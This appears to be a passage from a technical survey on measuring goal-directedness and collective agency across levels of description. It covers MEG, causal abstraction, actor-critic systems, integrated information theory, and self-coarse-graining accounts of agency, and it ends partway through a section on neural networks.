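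However, a merged decision leaves out anything the agent learns between the steps. Suppose the cheese jumps left or right at random before each of two moves, and the mouse always follows it. With two separate decisions, MEG is 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 nats. If the observer treats the moves as one plan and records only the cheese's first position, the second move looks random. MEG then falls to 0.69 nats, losing the half of the evidence for the goal that came from the mouse's response to the second jump.

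A coarser observer might record only where the mouse ends up after two steps. Left-right and right-left both bring it back to where it started, so there are three possible results, and two random moves produce them with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Against a uniform baseline of 1/3 each, a randomly moving mouse scores 0.06 nats for the goal of staying where it is, and a mouse that always goes right-right scores ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Using 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 as the baseline corrects these scores to 0 and ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

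### Near and distant outcomes

A goal-directedness score can also depend on whether the observer looks at an action's outcomes after a minute or after a year. Suppose a nearer outcome, S, lies between a decision and a later outcome, T, so that the decision gives no further information about T once S is known. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent is then at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T, if the observer allows all utility functions over each.

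The proof turns any utility function over the later outcome into one over the nearer outcome. Say a mouse cares only about being well fed next week, with a utility of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. If a full store of cheese tomorrow gives it a 90% chance of being well fed next week, and an empty store gives it 30%, the new function assigns 0.9 to the full store and 0.3 to the empty one. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so the most random policy at each level of expected utility is also the same. The two functions therefore predict the mouse's behaviour equally well.

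MacDermott and colleagues call the nearer outcome a pseudo-terminal goal, because the agent behaves as if it wanted that outcome for its own sake. An agent that is goal-directed towards an outcome next week must also be goal-directed towards the nearer outcome tomorrow, so an observer needn't wait for distant consequences. But a high score for tomorrow does not show that the agent cares about next week.

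The effect of refining outcomes is a special case of this theorem. The arm a mouse enters determines whether it gets the cheese, so the mouse is at least as goal-directed towards arms as towards cheese. This is why the mouse that always goes east scores 1.39 for arms and only 0.29 for cheese. Under these conditions, finer and nearer outcomes never score lower than the coarser and later ones they determine. A search for the highest score would therefore tend to end with the agent's own actions, whereas effective information can peak at a coarse grain. This means the search can't identify the outcome the agent is pursuing.

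The theorem also depends on how completely the observer describes the nearer outcome. Suppose a mouse can eat all its cheese now or bury half of it, and it will be equally well fed tomorrow either way. If it always buries half, its score is 0 for being well fed tomorrow and can be as high as 0.69 for being well fed next week. The later outcome can score higher because the decision affects next week through the buried cheese, which "well fed tomorrow" leaves out. If the observer's description of tomorrow includes the buried cheese, the score for tomorrow is at least as high as the score for next week.

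## When a group can faithfully be modelled as one agent

A search for the highest goal-directedness score tends to end with the agent's own actions, so it can't show at which grain an agent exists. Another method starts with a proposed coarse description, such as "this country is a single agent", and tests whether its predictions are right. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) develops such a test, under which a group is a collective agent if a coarse model that replaces its members with one rational agent correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the group. Unlike many philosophical accounts of group agency, the test doesn't depend on what the members intend or believe about one another.

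### Two routes to one prediction

The test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which studies when a coarse causal model correctly predicts the effects of every permitted intervention on a finer one. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) introduced the theory's central condition, and *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates it with a vote on a proposal. A campaign can air either, both or neither of two advertisements to 99 voters. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The fine model records every vote, while the coarse model records only the number of votes for the proposal in each group and which side wins.

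Two maps connect the models. The value map τ turns a fine state into a coarse one, here by adding up the votes in each group. The intervention map ω turns a fine intervention into a coarse one, and here it leaves "air the first advertisement" unchanged. We can then predict how the advertisement affects the group totals either by airing it in the fine model and adding up the votes, or by airing it in the coarse model and reading off the totals. The coarse model is faithful if both methods give the same probabilities for the group totals under every permitted intervention.

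Whether the coarse model is faithful depends largely on which interventions are permitted. Setting all 33 votes has a counterpart in the coarse model because it fixes the group's total, but making only one voter vote yes does not. Total cholesterol, the ambiguous macro variable discussed earlier, fails the test if every way of raising it is permitted.

A modeller who can choose the intervention map freely can hide differences between models. Beckers and Halpern compare a model in which a second variable copies the first with one in which the two variables are independent. The only permitted intervention in the copying model sets the first variable, and the only one in the independent model sets both variables to the same value. If the intervention map matches these two interventions, each model counts as an abstraction of the other, although only one contains a causal link. Beckers and Halpern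 therefore derive the intervention map from the value map. A fine intervention corresponds to a coarse one only if both leave exactly the same coarse states possible. They also define a strong abstraction, in which every possible coarse intervention is implemented by some fine one.

### What counts as an agent

The test also needs a definition of an agent that works at any grain. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

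Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips to the opposite side with probability 0.75, choosing left gives the better odds, and a mouse that has learned about the change will switch to left.

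To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable in a causal model a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on the others. The mechanism variable for the mouse's choice is its policy, the one for its position is the probability of slipping, and the one for whether it gets the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right. The policy depends on the other two mechanism variables.

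Kenton and colleagues use experiments on mechanism variables to find an agent's goals. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice. This shows that it values its position only as a means to the cheese. In the same experiment on the cheese, which has no further effects in the model, the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is likely to be, so it values the cheese for its own sake.

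Jørgensen and colleagues use the same two layers of variables but define an agent as a mechanism variable that responds rationally to a utility function. Let c be a setting of all the other mechanism variables, and let F(c) be the policy that the mechanism adopts in that setting. If rationality means choosing a best response, the mechanism is an agent with utility function U when, for every c,

F(c) ∈ argmax over policies s of E[U | s, c]

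This means that no other policy has a higher expected utility, whatever the rest of the system is like. The definition also allows other ideas of rationality.

If U can be any utility function, every variable is an agent. When U always equals 7, for example, all policies are equally good, so any behaviour is a best response. The rock in the pipe is an agent with this utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this, noting that such a description makes no false predictions but also no informative ones. They call an agent non-trivial if, given the same observations, it behaves differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. By this definition, the mouse on the ice is a non-trivial agent but the rock is not.

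This requirement excludes things that never adapt, but it does not exclude constant utility functions. A faulty traffic light that changes its sequence whenever engineers reprogram the light at the next junction, with no benefit to anyone, would count as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function. The claim that something is an agent is therefore informative only if we know which utility function it responds to and whether that function rules out any behaviour. MEG, the score based on prediction, handles this case better because a constant utility function predicts behaviour no better than chance and scores 0.

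Whether a system adapts can also depend on how much of its history the model covers. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

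### Replacing several agents with one

To test whether a group is a collective agent, Jørgensen and colleagues compare a fine model that contains the members with a coarse model that contains one agent in their place. Both models have mechanism variables. The modeller first assigns to each coarse variable the fine variables it stands for, without using any fine variable twice. The value map τ then translates the values of ordinary variables, and the intervention map ω translates settings of mechanism variables. The coarse model is an abstraction of the fine one if

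P(τ(V) | do(i)) = P*(V* | do(ω(i)))

for every intervention i that ω can translate. V and V* are the ordinary variables of the fine and coarse models, and P and P* are the probabilities the two models give. On the left, we intervene in the fine model and translate the result up. On the right, we translate the intervention up and apply it in the coarse model. The condition includes the case of no intervention at all, so the models must also agree when nobody interferes.

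Because agents respond to one another, a model can have more than one equilibrium, meaning a set of policies that are all best responses to each other. In that case, the two models must have the same set of possible outcome distributions. The condition does not describe how agents reach an equilibrium, and agents that learn by adjusting to one another may cycle without reaching one.

Members who share a goal can still fail this test. In one example in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, two players each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. There are two equilibria, one where both choose 0 and one where both choose 1, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. The coarse model therefore leaves out an outcome that the fine model allows,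 so the players are not a collective agent.

If each player instead chooses as though the other will then respond to that choice, both choose 1 and the single-agent model is faithful. Whether a group is a collective agent can therefore depend on how its members reason as well as on what they want.

The algorithm in *Discovering Agents* assigns decisions to the same agent if they are connected through the same utility. When Kenton and colleagues apply it to a game in which a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, it merges them into one agent. They regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it. The test of Jørgensen and colleagues also checks whether the players coordinate as a single agent would, so it does not merge them just because their goals match.

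### When no coarse agent can appear

If no member of a group ever adapts, can the group as a whole be an agent? Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it can't, under two conditions. Their Proposition 16 concerns strong abstractions, in which some fine intervention implements every setting of the coarse mechanisms. It states that a coarse variable is not a non-trivial agent if:

- the value map is one-to-one for the variables that directly influence the coarse variable, so it merges no two of their fine states; and
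- all the fine mechanisms that make up the coarse variable are independent, meaning that each keeps the same setting whatever the other mechanisms do.

To see why, take any two settings of the other mechanisms in the coarse model. Because the abstraction is strong, we can produce both by intervening on the fine model. The group's members have independent mechanisms, so they respond to any given input in the same way under both settings. The coarse description preserves every distinction between inputs, so the group's coarse response to each coarse input is also the same. The coarse model must agree with the fine model, so the coarse variable doesn't adapt between the two settings. Since the settings were arbitrary, it never adapts, so it can't be a non-trivial agent.

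The value map has to be one-to-one because merging input states can make a fixed policy look adaptive. Suppose a heater is on whenever the temperature outside is below 18°C and off otherwise, and an observer records only whether it is below 20°C. In a cold climate, nearly all readings below 20°C are also below 18°C, so the heater is almost always on when the observer records "below 20". In a mild climate, many of these readings are between 18°C and 20°C, so the heater is often off. In the observer's record, the heater seems to change its policy with the climate, although it follows one fixed rule.

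In *Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2026) prove that, for models of several agents, if the coarse model contains a causal dependency, the fine model contains one too. They also show that abstracting a causal model and then turning it into a game gives the same result as doing the two steps in the opposite order.

Proposition 16 could help to show that a group of fixed components has not become a collective agent, but it does not apply to groups of people or learning machines, because their members adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first example of such a theorem and say that a fuller theory is still needed.

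### The actor and the critic

The proposition does not apply to actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses an action based on these predictions. The critic's utility depends only on the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action it takes. Neither part has the reward as its utility, yet the system as a whole seems to pursue reward.

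*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* analyses an actor-critic system with one decision, two actions and two states. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.8. A reward arrives with probability 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. The critic's most accurate predictions are the true chances of a reward, which are 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 for action 0 and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 for action 1. The actor therefore takes action 1.

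If the two states swap their reward probabilities, the critic's predictions become 0.66 and 0.26, and the actor switches to action 0. But if we freeze the critic's predictions at 0.34 and 0.74 before the swap, the actor keeps taking action 1, although action 0 would now bring a reward more than twice as often. The critic's objective doesn't favour reward either, because its expected squared error is the same for accurate predictions of 0.34 and 0.66.

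The coarse model leaves out the critic. It has one agent, whose action affects the state and then the reward, and whose utility is the reward. The agent compares the chances of a reward from the two actions, which are the same values an accurate critic would give the actor. The agent therefore takes the same action as the fine system for every setting of the state and reward probabilities. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a strong abstraction of the fine one and that its single agent responds rationally to the reward.

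The coarse model solves a puzzle about incentives. According to a standard criterion for diagrams with one agent, an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. The state is on no such path for the actor or the critic, which suggests that neither has an incentive to control it. In the coarse model, the state lies between the action and the reward, and the criterion gives the expected incentive.

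Kenton and colleagues had already drawn this single-agent diagram and called it an accurate but less detailed description of the system. They did not explain what made it accurate, or why it was a better simplification than a single-agent diagram they rejected, which treats only the critic as an agent. Causal abstraction provides a criterion for answering both questions.

The coarse single-agent model is faithful only for interventions it can represent, and it cannot represent interventions on the critic. If someone sets the critic's predictions to 0.9 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1, the actor takes action 0 whatever the real chances of a reward are. The coarse model is enough to predict what the system will do when its environment changes, but predicting the effects of tampering with the critic or training it badly requires the finer model.

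### Countries as agents in a voting simulation

Merging many agents is harder than leaving one out. In a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, Jørgensen and colleagues tested how well they could model each country as one agent when its citizens vote on how much it should pollute. Each citizen gains from the country's own pollution, up to a point, and loses from the total pollution of all five. If q is the country's pollution and Q is the total, citizen i's utility is

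a_i q − b_i q² − d_i Q²

where a_i, b_i and d_i are that citizen's own parameters. An intervention lowers a_i for some or all citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. The fine model then finds an equilibrium among all the citizens. The coarse model contains only five agents, one for each country, with utility functions of the same form.

The simulation compared three voting rules:

- **Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG).** Citizens report their preferences, and a system of payments makes it in their interest to be honest. The country then chooses the pollution level that maximizes the sum of its citizens' utilities.
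- **Median voting.** The country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels.
- **Random dictator.** The country picks one citizen at random and adopts that citizen's preferred level.

A neural network learned the intervention map from 1,000 sampled interventions. Its input was the change in every citizen's preferences, and its output was one preference parameter for each country. From these parameters, the coarse model calculated how much each country would pollute. Following *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), the simulation measured how far apart the two routes were instead of requiring them to agree exactly. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels that would occur without intervention. The table gives the errors summed over the five countries and averaged over 500 new interventions.

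| Voting rule | Error of the agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under VCG, each country can be modelled exactly as a single agent, because the sum of its citizens' utilities has the same form as one citizen's utility, with the citizens' parameters added together. The remaining error of 0.062 therefore comes from the learning procedure, not the single-agent model. Nobody has derived such an exact match for median voting, so the small error there is evidence that pollution can be predicted from the citizens' preferences.

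It is weaker evidence that the countries behave like agents. In the coarse model, a country's equilibrium pollution is

q = α/2 − δQ

where α measures how much the country gains from polluting and δ measures how strongly it reacts to the total. The procedure estimates δ in advance, and the network then supplies α for each intervention. For any pollution levels at all, setting α = 2(q + δQ) for each country makes the coarse model reproduce them exactly. Suppose a perverse voting rule made a country pollute more whenever its citizens wanted less pollution. A sufficiently flexible network could learn to give that country a higher α in those cases, and the error would still be low. The score therefore can't distinguish an agent from any other system whose output the network can predict.

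A stricter version would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens' preferences. The agent model would then have to predict how the country reacts to changes elsewhere, using a single value of δ. The baseline could also be more demanding, because a constant prediction ignores the interventions. Comparing the agent model with a network that predicts pollution directly from the citizens' preferences would show how much the assumption of agency adds.

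The result for the random dictator shows that one fixed utility function for each country predicts poorly, but it does not show that the countries lack agency in any particular draw. Once the five dictators are known, each country is exactly an agent with its dictator's utility function. The network has no information about who was drawn, and the draw matters a great deal, as the baseline's error is almost four times as large as under the other rules. A coarse model that also drew each country's utility function at random could give the right probabilities for each outcome.

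The problem with flexible maps is more general. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can count as an implementation of any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, such maps achieved a perfect score even for untrained language models with random weights. Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately leave the intervention map almost unrestricted because they think further restrictions should depend on the application. A claim that a group is an agent is therefore less informative when the map supporting it is less restricted.

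### Several faithful grains

Causal abstraction gives each coarse model a pass or a fail, so models at several grains can pass, whereas a search for the highest EI selects a single grain. For the actor-critic system, the two-agent and one-agent models are both faithful, but the goals differ between them. In the two-agent model, the critic is rational with respect to accurate predictions and the actor with respect to the critic's approval. In the one-agent model, the whole system is rational with respect to reward. These descriptions don't conflict because they concern different agents.

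Rubenstein and colleagues prove that if causal model A is an exact transformation of B, and B is an exact transformation of C, then A is an exact transformation of C. A faithful model of an economy could therefore be built from a faithful model of its firms, which could be built from a model of their employees. Each new model may represent fewer interventions than the one it was built from, as happened when the actor-critic model left out the critic.

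The exact test needs no reference distribution, because the two routes must agree for every permitted intervention, however often it occurs. By contrast, EI depends on how often one sets the system to each state, and MEG depends on what counts as chance behaviour. Once errors are allowed, as in the voting simulation, the test does need a reference distribution, because the average error depends on which interventions one samples. The simulation lowered each citizen's a_i by at most 0.1, so a model that does well in this range might do badly with larger changes.

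The observer also still has to choose the variables, and that choice affects what counts as a decision or a goal. Kenton and colleagues give an example in which a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are correct or incorrect. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If it leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out the reading, the thermometer becomes the goal, since the designer adapts the blueprint to get the right kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction between these models. Each correctly describes how the variables it includes respond to one another.

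## Proposals that the system itself fixes the scale of its agency

Models of the same system at several grains can all be valid under causal abstraction, and an observer still has to choose the variables. Some researchers think that the right grain for describing an agent is a fact about the system that an observer can discover but not choose. To support this, they need a property that is related to agency and picks out one grain without reference to anyone's purposes.

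### Agents as peaks of effective information

Hoel proposed such a property in a 2017 essay, *Agent Above, Atom Below*. The Institute for Advanced Study's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* describes the puzzle that there are no agents among the atoms, although reductionists hold that all behaviour comes from interactions between particles.

Hoel uses the peak in effective information (EI) to fix the scale of agency. A living thing keeps its organization while it replaces its molecules, so a model of the organism describes something stable, unlike a model of its particular atoms. He argues that agents and their intentions causally emerge from physics in this way, and that modeling an agent as atoms gives a poor causal model.

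Aaronson found nothing in the essay that an orthodox reductionist would dispute. A peak in EI also doesn't show that a system is an agent. In the four-state chain, grouping states 1, 2 and 3 gives the highest EI, but the chain isn't pursuing anything. EI can rank descriptions of any system, so a peak can at most indicate which grain to use for something we already know to be an agent.

### Systems that constrain themselves

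Integrated information theory (IIT), which Tononi introduced in 2004 as a theory of consciousness, has a stricter condition. The system as a whole must have effects on itself. Integrated information, or Φ, is a measure of how much less the system's parts specify about its past and future states, once the system is cut in two, than the whole does. The calculation covers every possible cut, and Φ is the smallest loss.

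Suppose two switches copy each other's state at every step. If we cut the connection from the first to the second and feed the second random noise instead, the second switch's next state becomes unpredictable, and the pair's present state carries 1 bit less information about its next state. Cutting the other connection loses the same amount, so the pair is integrated. If each switch copies only its own state, separating them loses no information, and Φ is 0. Φ is also 0 for any network whose signals run one way from input to output, because no signal returns to the earlier parts.

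Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, applied this idea to goals. Animats are simulated organisms with small networks for brains. Two types evolved in the same environment and became equally good at their task. In one, all connections ran one way. In the other, some elements constrained one another in loops, and only this type counted as an entity with its own causal border. Albantakis argued that if a goal means something to the system itself, it must be present in the system's internal causal structure. An observer may still find it useful to describe the one-way animat as having goals. MEG, by contrast, would give the two animats the same score if they behaved alike.

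### A block-catching agent at two grains

In 2020, Albantakis and colleagues used Φ to compare two descriptions of the same animat. The animat moves left or right to catch some falling blocks and avoid others, and it succeeds 97.7% of the time.

The macro description has seven on/off elements: two sensors, two motors and three internal elements called A, B and C. The micro description has 72 logic gates, and four micro steps make one macro step. Each macro element is a "black box", a group of gates that an observer represents by the state of its output gate alone. A, B and C together contain 43 gates.

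For the state they analysed, Φ was 0.032 for the 43 gates and 0.213 for the system of A, B and C, almost seven times higher. They used the same set of cuts at both levels, always between gates, because grouping gates into larger elements could otherwise raise Φ by hiding a weak connection inside one of them. The least damaging cut was also the same at both levels, separating one of B's input gates from an AND gate in the next layer.

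This cut does more damage at the macro level because its effects have more time to spread. Over a single micro step, the cut affects only the two gates on either side of it. Over the four micro steps that make up a macro step, the disturbance can reach the output of B. It then weakens the link between A and the next state of B, along with what the pairs AB and BC specify about their causes. The cut affects three of the macro system's five mechanisms, meaning elements or combinations of elements that specify something irreducible, but only two of the micro system's 55. Albantakis and colleagues concluded that the macro system is more autonomous than the gates that compose it.

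### The cause of "move left"

They also looked for the cause of a particular action. The animat moves left when its left motor is on and its right motor is off. They measure a cause's strength, α, as the number of bits by which it raises the probability of an event beyond what its parts would separately.

At the micro level, the final gate of each motor is an AND gate. The left gate is on because both of its inputs were on. With random inputs it would be on a quarter of the time, so this cause has a strength of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The right gate is off because one of its inputs was off. With random inputs it would be off three quarters of the time, so its cause has a strength of log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits. The two gates have no inputs in common, so the combination "left on, right off" has no cause beyond the two separate ones.

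At the macro level, the left motor is on because one sensor and A were off and C was on at the previous macro step, a cause with a strength of 1.30 bits. The right motor is off because A was off (0.25 bits). The two motor states together, which make up "move left", also have their own cause, the same state of the sensor, A and C (0.35 bits). "Move left" therefore has an irreducible cause as a single action only at the macro level.

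*Only what exists can cause* (2022) bases a general account of action on this kind of analysis. In IIT, an entity exists for itself only if it is a maximum of integrated information, and only such an entity can be an intrinsic cause. When someone decides to raise an arm, the causal process begins in a large entity of this kind in the cortex, and the motor neurons and muscles carry out the movement. A rock that crushes a car is not an intrinsic cause, because it is only an aggregate of much smaller entities. On this view, the grain of an agent is the grain of the entity in which its actions begin.

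### How much the experiment supports

The experiment shows that a macro description can score higher on Φ, but it does not show that the animat is more goal-directed at the macro level. The gates and the seven elements are two descriptions of the same animat making the same moves, so any score based on those moves is the same for both. High Φ and behaviour that looks goal-directed can also occur without each other. The one-way animats are fit for their task with a Φ of 0. *Fixed Buckets Can’t (Phenomenally) Bind* recounts how Aaronson showed that a grid of XOR gates, which output 1 if their inputs differ, has a high Φ even when every gate sits at 0 and does nothing.

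The macro grouping was also designed into the circuit, not found by searching over its 72 gates. The result shows that such a grouping can score higher than its own gates. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that an exhaustive search wasn't feasible, and that smaller sets of gates or intermediate groupings might score higher still. Under IIT, only the highest-scoring of the overlapping candidates counts, so it remains open whether A, B and C are the animat's real grain.

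Another weakness of the comparison of causes is that it changes the units and the time step together. The final gates of the motors share no inputs one micro step back, but A influences both motors over a macro step. The micro analysis traced causes one step at a time. Taking the state of all the gates four steps earlier as the candidate cause might have revealed a joint cause for the two motors at the micro scale as well.

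Albantakis and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that the macro grain is arbitrary. Using only the micro description, they traced the causes of the action, and the causes of those causes, back through the gates. After an initial stretch inside the motors, causal strength peaked every four steps, at the output gates of A, B and C. These gates are bottlenecks, with many connections in and out. Someone who had never seen the design could find them this way and arrive at the macro grain. This doesn't show that the grain is unique, because a circuit can have bottlenecks at several scales.

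They also distinguish a record of what happened from an account of what caused what. The states of all 72 gates over 32 steps are a complete record, but they don't show which earlier event explains the move. Albantakis's earlier essay suggests that we need to establish what the system is before asking what its goals are. Φ is meant to identify the system, and a measure such as MEG could then be applied to it.

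### Finding a system's own grain

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the 2023 version of the theory, gives the rule for choosing among grains. An entity's units may be molecules, neurons or brain regions, and their updates may take microseconds or minutes. Under this rule, the correct grain is the one that gives the entity the most integrated information.

Without further conditions, a researcher could raise the score by inventing convenient units. In 2026, Marshall and colleagues therefore required a macro unit to have integrated information of its own, and more of it than any smaller system that could be built from its parts. In one of their examples, four micro units form a square with strong horizontal connections. Without vertical connections, each micro unit scores 0.024 by itself and a vertical pair scores 0, so the pair is not a macro unit. With a very weak vertical connection,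 the pair scores 0.005, which is still too low. The pair becomes a candidate only when the vertical connection is strong.

A macro unit must also have exactly two states, because a third would reintroduce micro-level distinctions. No micro unit can contribute to two macro units, since its causal power would be counted twice.

These conditions replaced the rule that all cuts must run between micro elements. Marshall and colleagues consider that rule inconsistent, because a system that exists as a set of macro units has no micro parts from its own perspective. The decisive cut in the block-catching animat runs through B, so the animat's macro-level Φ would have to be recalculated under the new rules.

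Their simplest example of a macro grain scoring higher than a micro grain has two noisy units. Each switches on with a probability of 0.95 if both are on, and otherwise with a probability of 0.05 or 0.06. As a pair of micro units, they score 0.005. Grouped into one macro unit that is on only if both are on, they score 0.788. The macro unit stays off with a probability of 0.997 and stays on with a probability of 0.90, so its present state is a very good guide to its past and future. In a system of four units, two macro units score 1.004 and the best micro system scores 0.044. In a system of eight, two black boxes observed over two steps score 1.118, and the best micro system scores 0.135.

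For the systems of four and eight units, Marshall and colleagues compared the macro system with every micro system but not with every other macro system. They showed that some macro grain scores highest, but not which one. Nobody can know the complete micro transition matrix of a brain, and they offer the method there only as a guide to likely candidates.

Proponents of integrated information theory accept that other grains can be useful. Ion channels, synapses and groups of neurons may all be local peaks of integrated information that help scientists explain and manipulate a brain. But they hold that only the grain with the overall maximum exists from the system's own perspective, and they use this to explain why an individual brain is conscious and a nation is not.

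### When the measure changes, the grain can change

In IIT, the system itself fixes the grain once a measure is in place, but the measure has changed several times. The latest revision comes from Mayner, Marshall and Tononi's *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (2026), which argues that a system can make a difference to itself only if it has alternatives. A switch that always stays as it is has none, because from its own perspective only one thing can ever happen. The revised score cannot exceed −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the next state that the system specifies, and a similar limit applies to its causes. A single switch that stays as it is with probability p now scores highest, at 0.427, when p ≈ 0.744, and scores 0 when p = 1.

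Macro descriptions often score highest because they remove noise, and the revision puts them at a disadvantage. The macro unit in the two-unit example stays off with probability 0.997, so its score cannot exceed −log₂ 0.997 ≈ 0.004. It previously scored 0.788, and it now scores lower than the micro pair. Mayner and colleagues varied the probability that a unit switches on when both are off, which was 0.05 in the original example. The macro unit scored higher than the pair only when that probability was above 0.096. The same calculation caps the two macro units in the four-unit system at about 0.02, below the best micro score of 0.044.

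The score doesn't single out a scale for the block-catching animat either. Its gates are deterministic, so every set of them scores 0. In the macro state that Albantakis and colleagues analysed, A and C are both on, which determines the next state of all three elements, so the macro system also scores 0 by the 2020 transition matrix.

Mayner and colleagues expect real macro systems to have more alternatives than their parts, because many micro patterns can underlie one macro state and the background keeps fluctuating. The methods of Marshall and colleagues can include these fluctuations, which could give the animat a positive score at the macro level. But the grain that scores highest then depends on how noisy the background is and which version of the measure one accepts.

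*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) requires the grain relevant to consciousness to come from the system's own dynamics, but leaves open whether integrated information, effective information or something else should select it.

### Systems that coarse-grain themselves

In the proposals so far, a researcher groups a system's states and scores each grouping. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, instead look for systems that do their own grouping and then act on the result. Their framework is conceptual, and they use it to judge familiar systems, without simulations or new experiments.

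Horibe and Suzuki's model has a loop between two levels. In the upward half, internal coarse-graining, the system compresses its many micro states into a few macro variables. In the downward half, those variables limit what the micro parts do next. Horibe and Suzuki call this downward causation, but they mean a constraint compatible with physics, such as a cell membrane that determines which molecules can meet.

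Bacteria are Horibe and Suzuki's main example. *E. coli* shuts down genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because in its usual surroundings warmth comes before a loss of oxygen. Temperature acts as a macro variable that anticipates a later state. This anticipation may be wrong, and Horibe and Suzuki call the difference between the anticipated and actual macro state the internal gap. The bacterium uses such gaps to correct itself. For instance, sugars normally attract it, but it swims away when their concentration becomes harmful.

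An outside observer also coarse-grains the system, using different variables, and models it as if it were pursuing an objective. The external gap is the difference between this model and the system's own dynamics. Horibe and Suzuki call a system an agent if and only if it has the loop and generates its own constraints instead of getting them from a designer.

| System | Compresses its own states | Macro variables constrain the parts | Verdict |
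|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | No | Not an agent |
| Variational autoencoder | Yes | No | Not an agent |
| Watt governor | No | Yes | Not an agent |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | Not an agent, because its objective comes from outside |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Minimal agent |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Fullest agency |

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to summarize data in a few numbers. The Watt governor controls a steam engine with spinning arms that rise and close the steam valve as the engine speeds up.

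On this account, a system that fails at its goal can still be an agent. A person with anxiety, for example, may keep anticipating threats that never arrive. Horibe and Suzuki take the persistent internal gap as evidence that the loop still works, though badly. The same person's actions might look like noise on a behavioural score.

The framework's verdicts depend on judgments that it doesn't make precise. The angle of the governor's arms is a single number that reflects the motion of an enormous number of particles, so it could easily count as a compressed state, but Horibe and Suzuki call it direct physical coupling. They suggest checking for the loop with EI and other information-theoretic measures, but acknowledge that these remain external evaluations. An observer who uses them must still propose the macro variables.

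In some cases the system's own rules fix the variables. In cell signalling, molecules can combine in an enormous number of ways, but each reaction depends on only a few features of the molecules involved. Modellers can work out from the reaction rules which distinctions ever matter, and these define coarse units called fragments. Fragments are a strong example of a grain that no observer chose. But the rules of the four-state chain also treat states 1, 2 and 3 alike, so this kind of internal grain is not specific to agents. The framework distinguishes agents from other systems by requiring that constraints be self-generated.

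That requirement concerns a system's history. Horibe and Suzuki say that the external gap is not a prediction error and can remain even if the observer's model matches the system's dynamics perfectly. Two physically identical systems, one evolved and one engineered, could then differ in agency even though no experiment on how they work now would tell them apart.

The proposed test is to change the environment and see whether the system reorganizes itself in ways that no fixed model of its objective would predict. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, *E. coli* evolved to weaken its response. A line of fruit flies kept in the dark for 1,400 generations acquired mutations that disabled light-receptor genes. In both cases, a population reorganized over many generations, while each bacterium or fly inherited its constraints, much as a thermostat gets its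 constraints from a designer. This is evidence that the lineage generates its own constraints, but it doesn't show whether the individual bacterium generates any. A bacterium does retreat from concentrated sugar within its own lifetime, but an engineer could build a controller that does the same.

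## Neurons, features and whole policies in trained networks

Trained neural networks are a good place to compare grains because an experimenter can record every internal value, change any of them and run the same situation again. Nobody can do this with every molecule in a bacterium. Researchers describe networks at three grains. A unit, or neuron, computes one number from its inputs. A feature is a pattern of activity across many units that represents something, such as the position of a piece of cheese. The whole policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action.

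To measure goal-directedness at any of these scales, an observer has to decide what counts as the choice, the goal and the evidence.

| Grain | Choice | Candidate goal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | The unit's output | The reward that the whole network earns | How the output, given the unit's inputs, affects the reward |
| Feature | Unclear, since a feature may stand for a target, a plan or a belief | Whatever the feature stands for | Whether behaviour follows when someone changes the feature |
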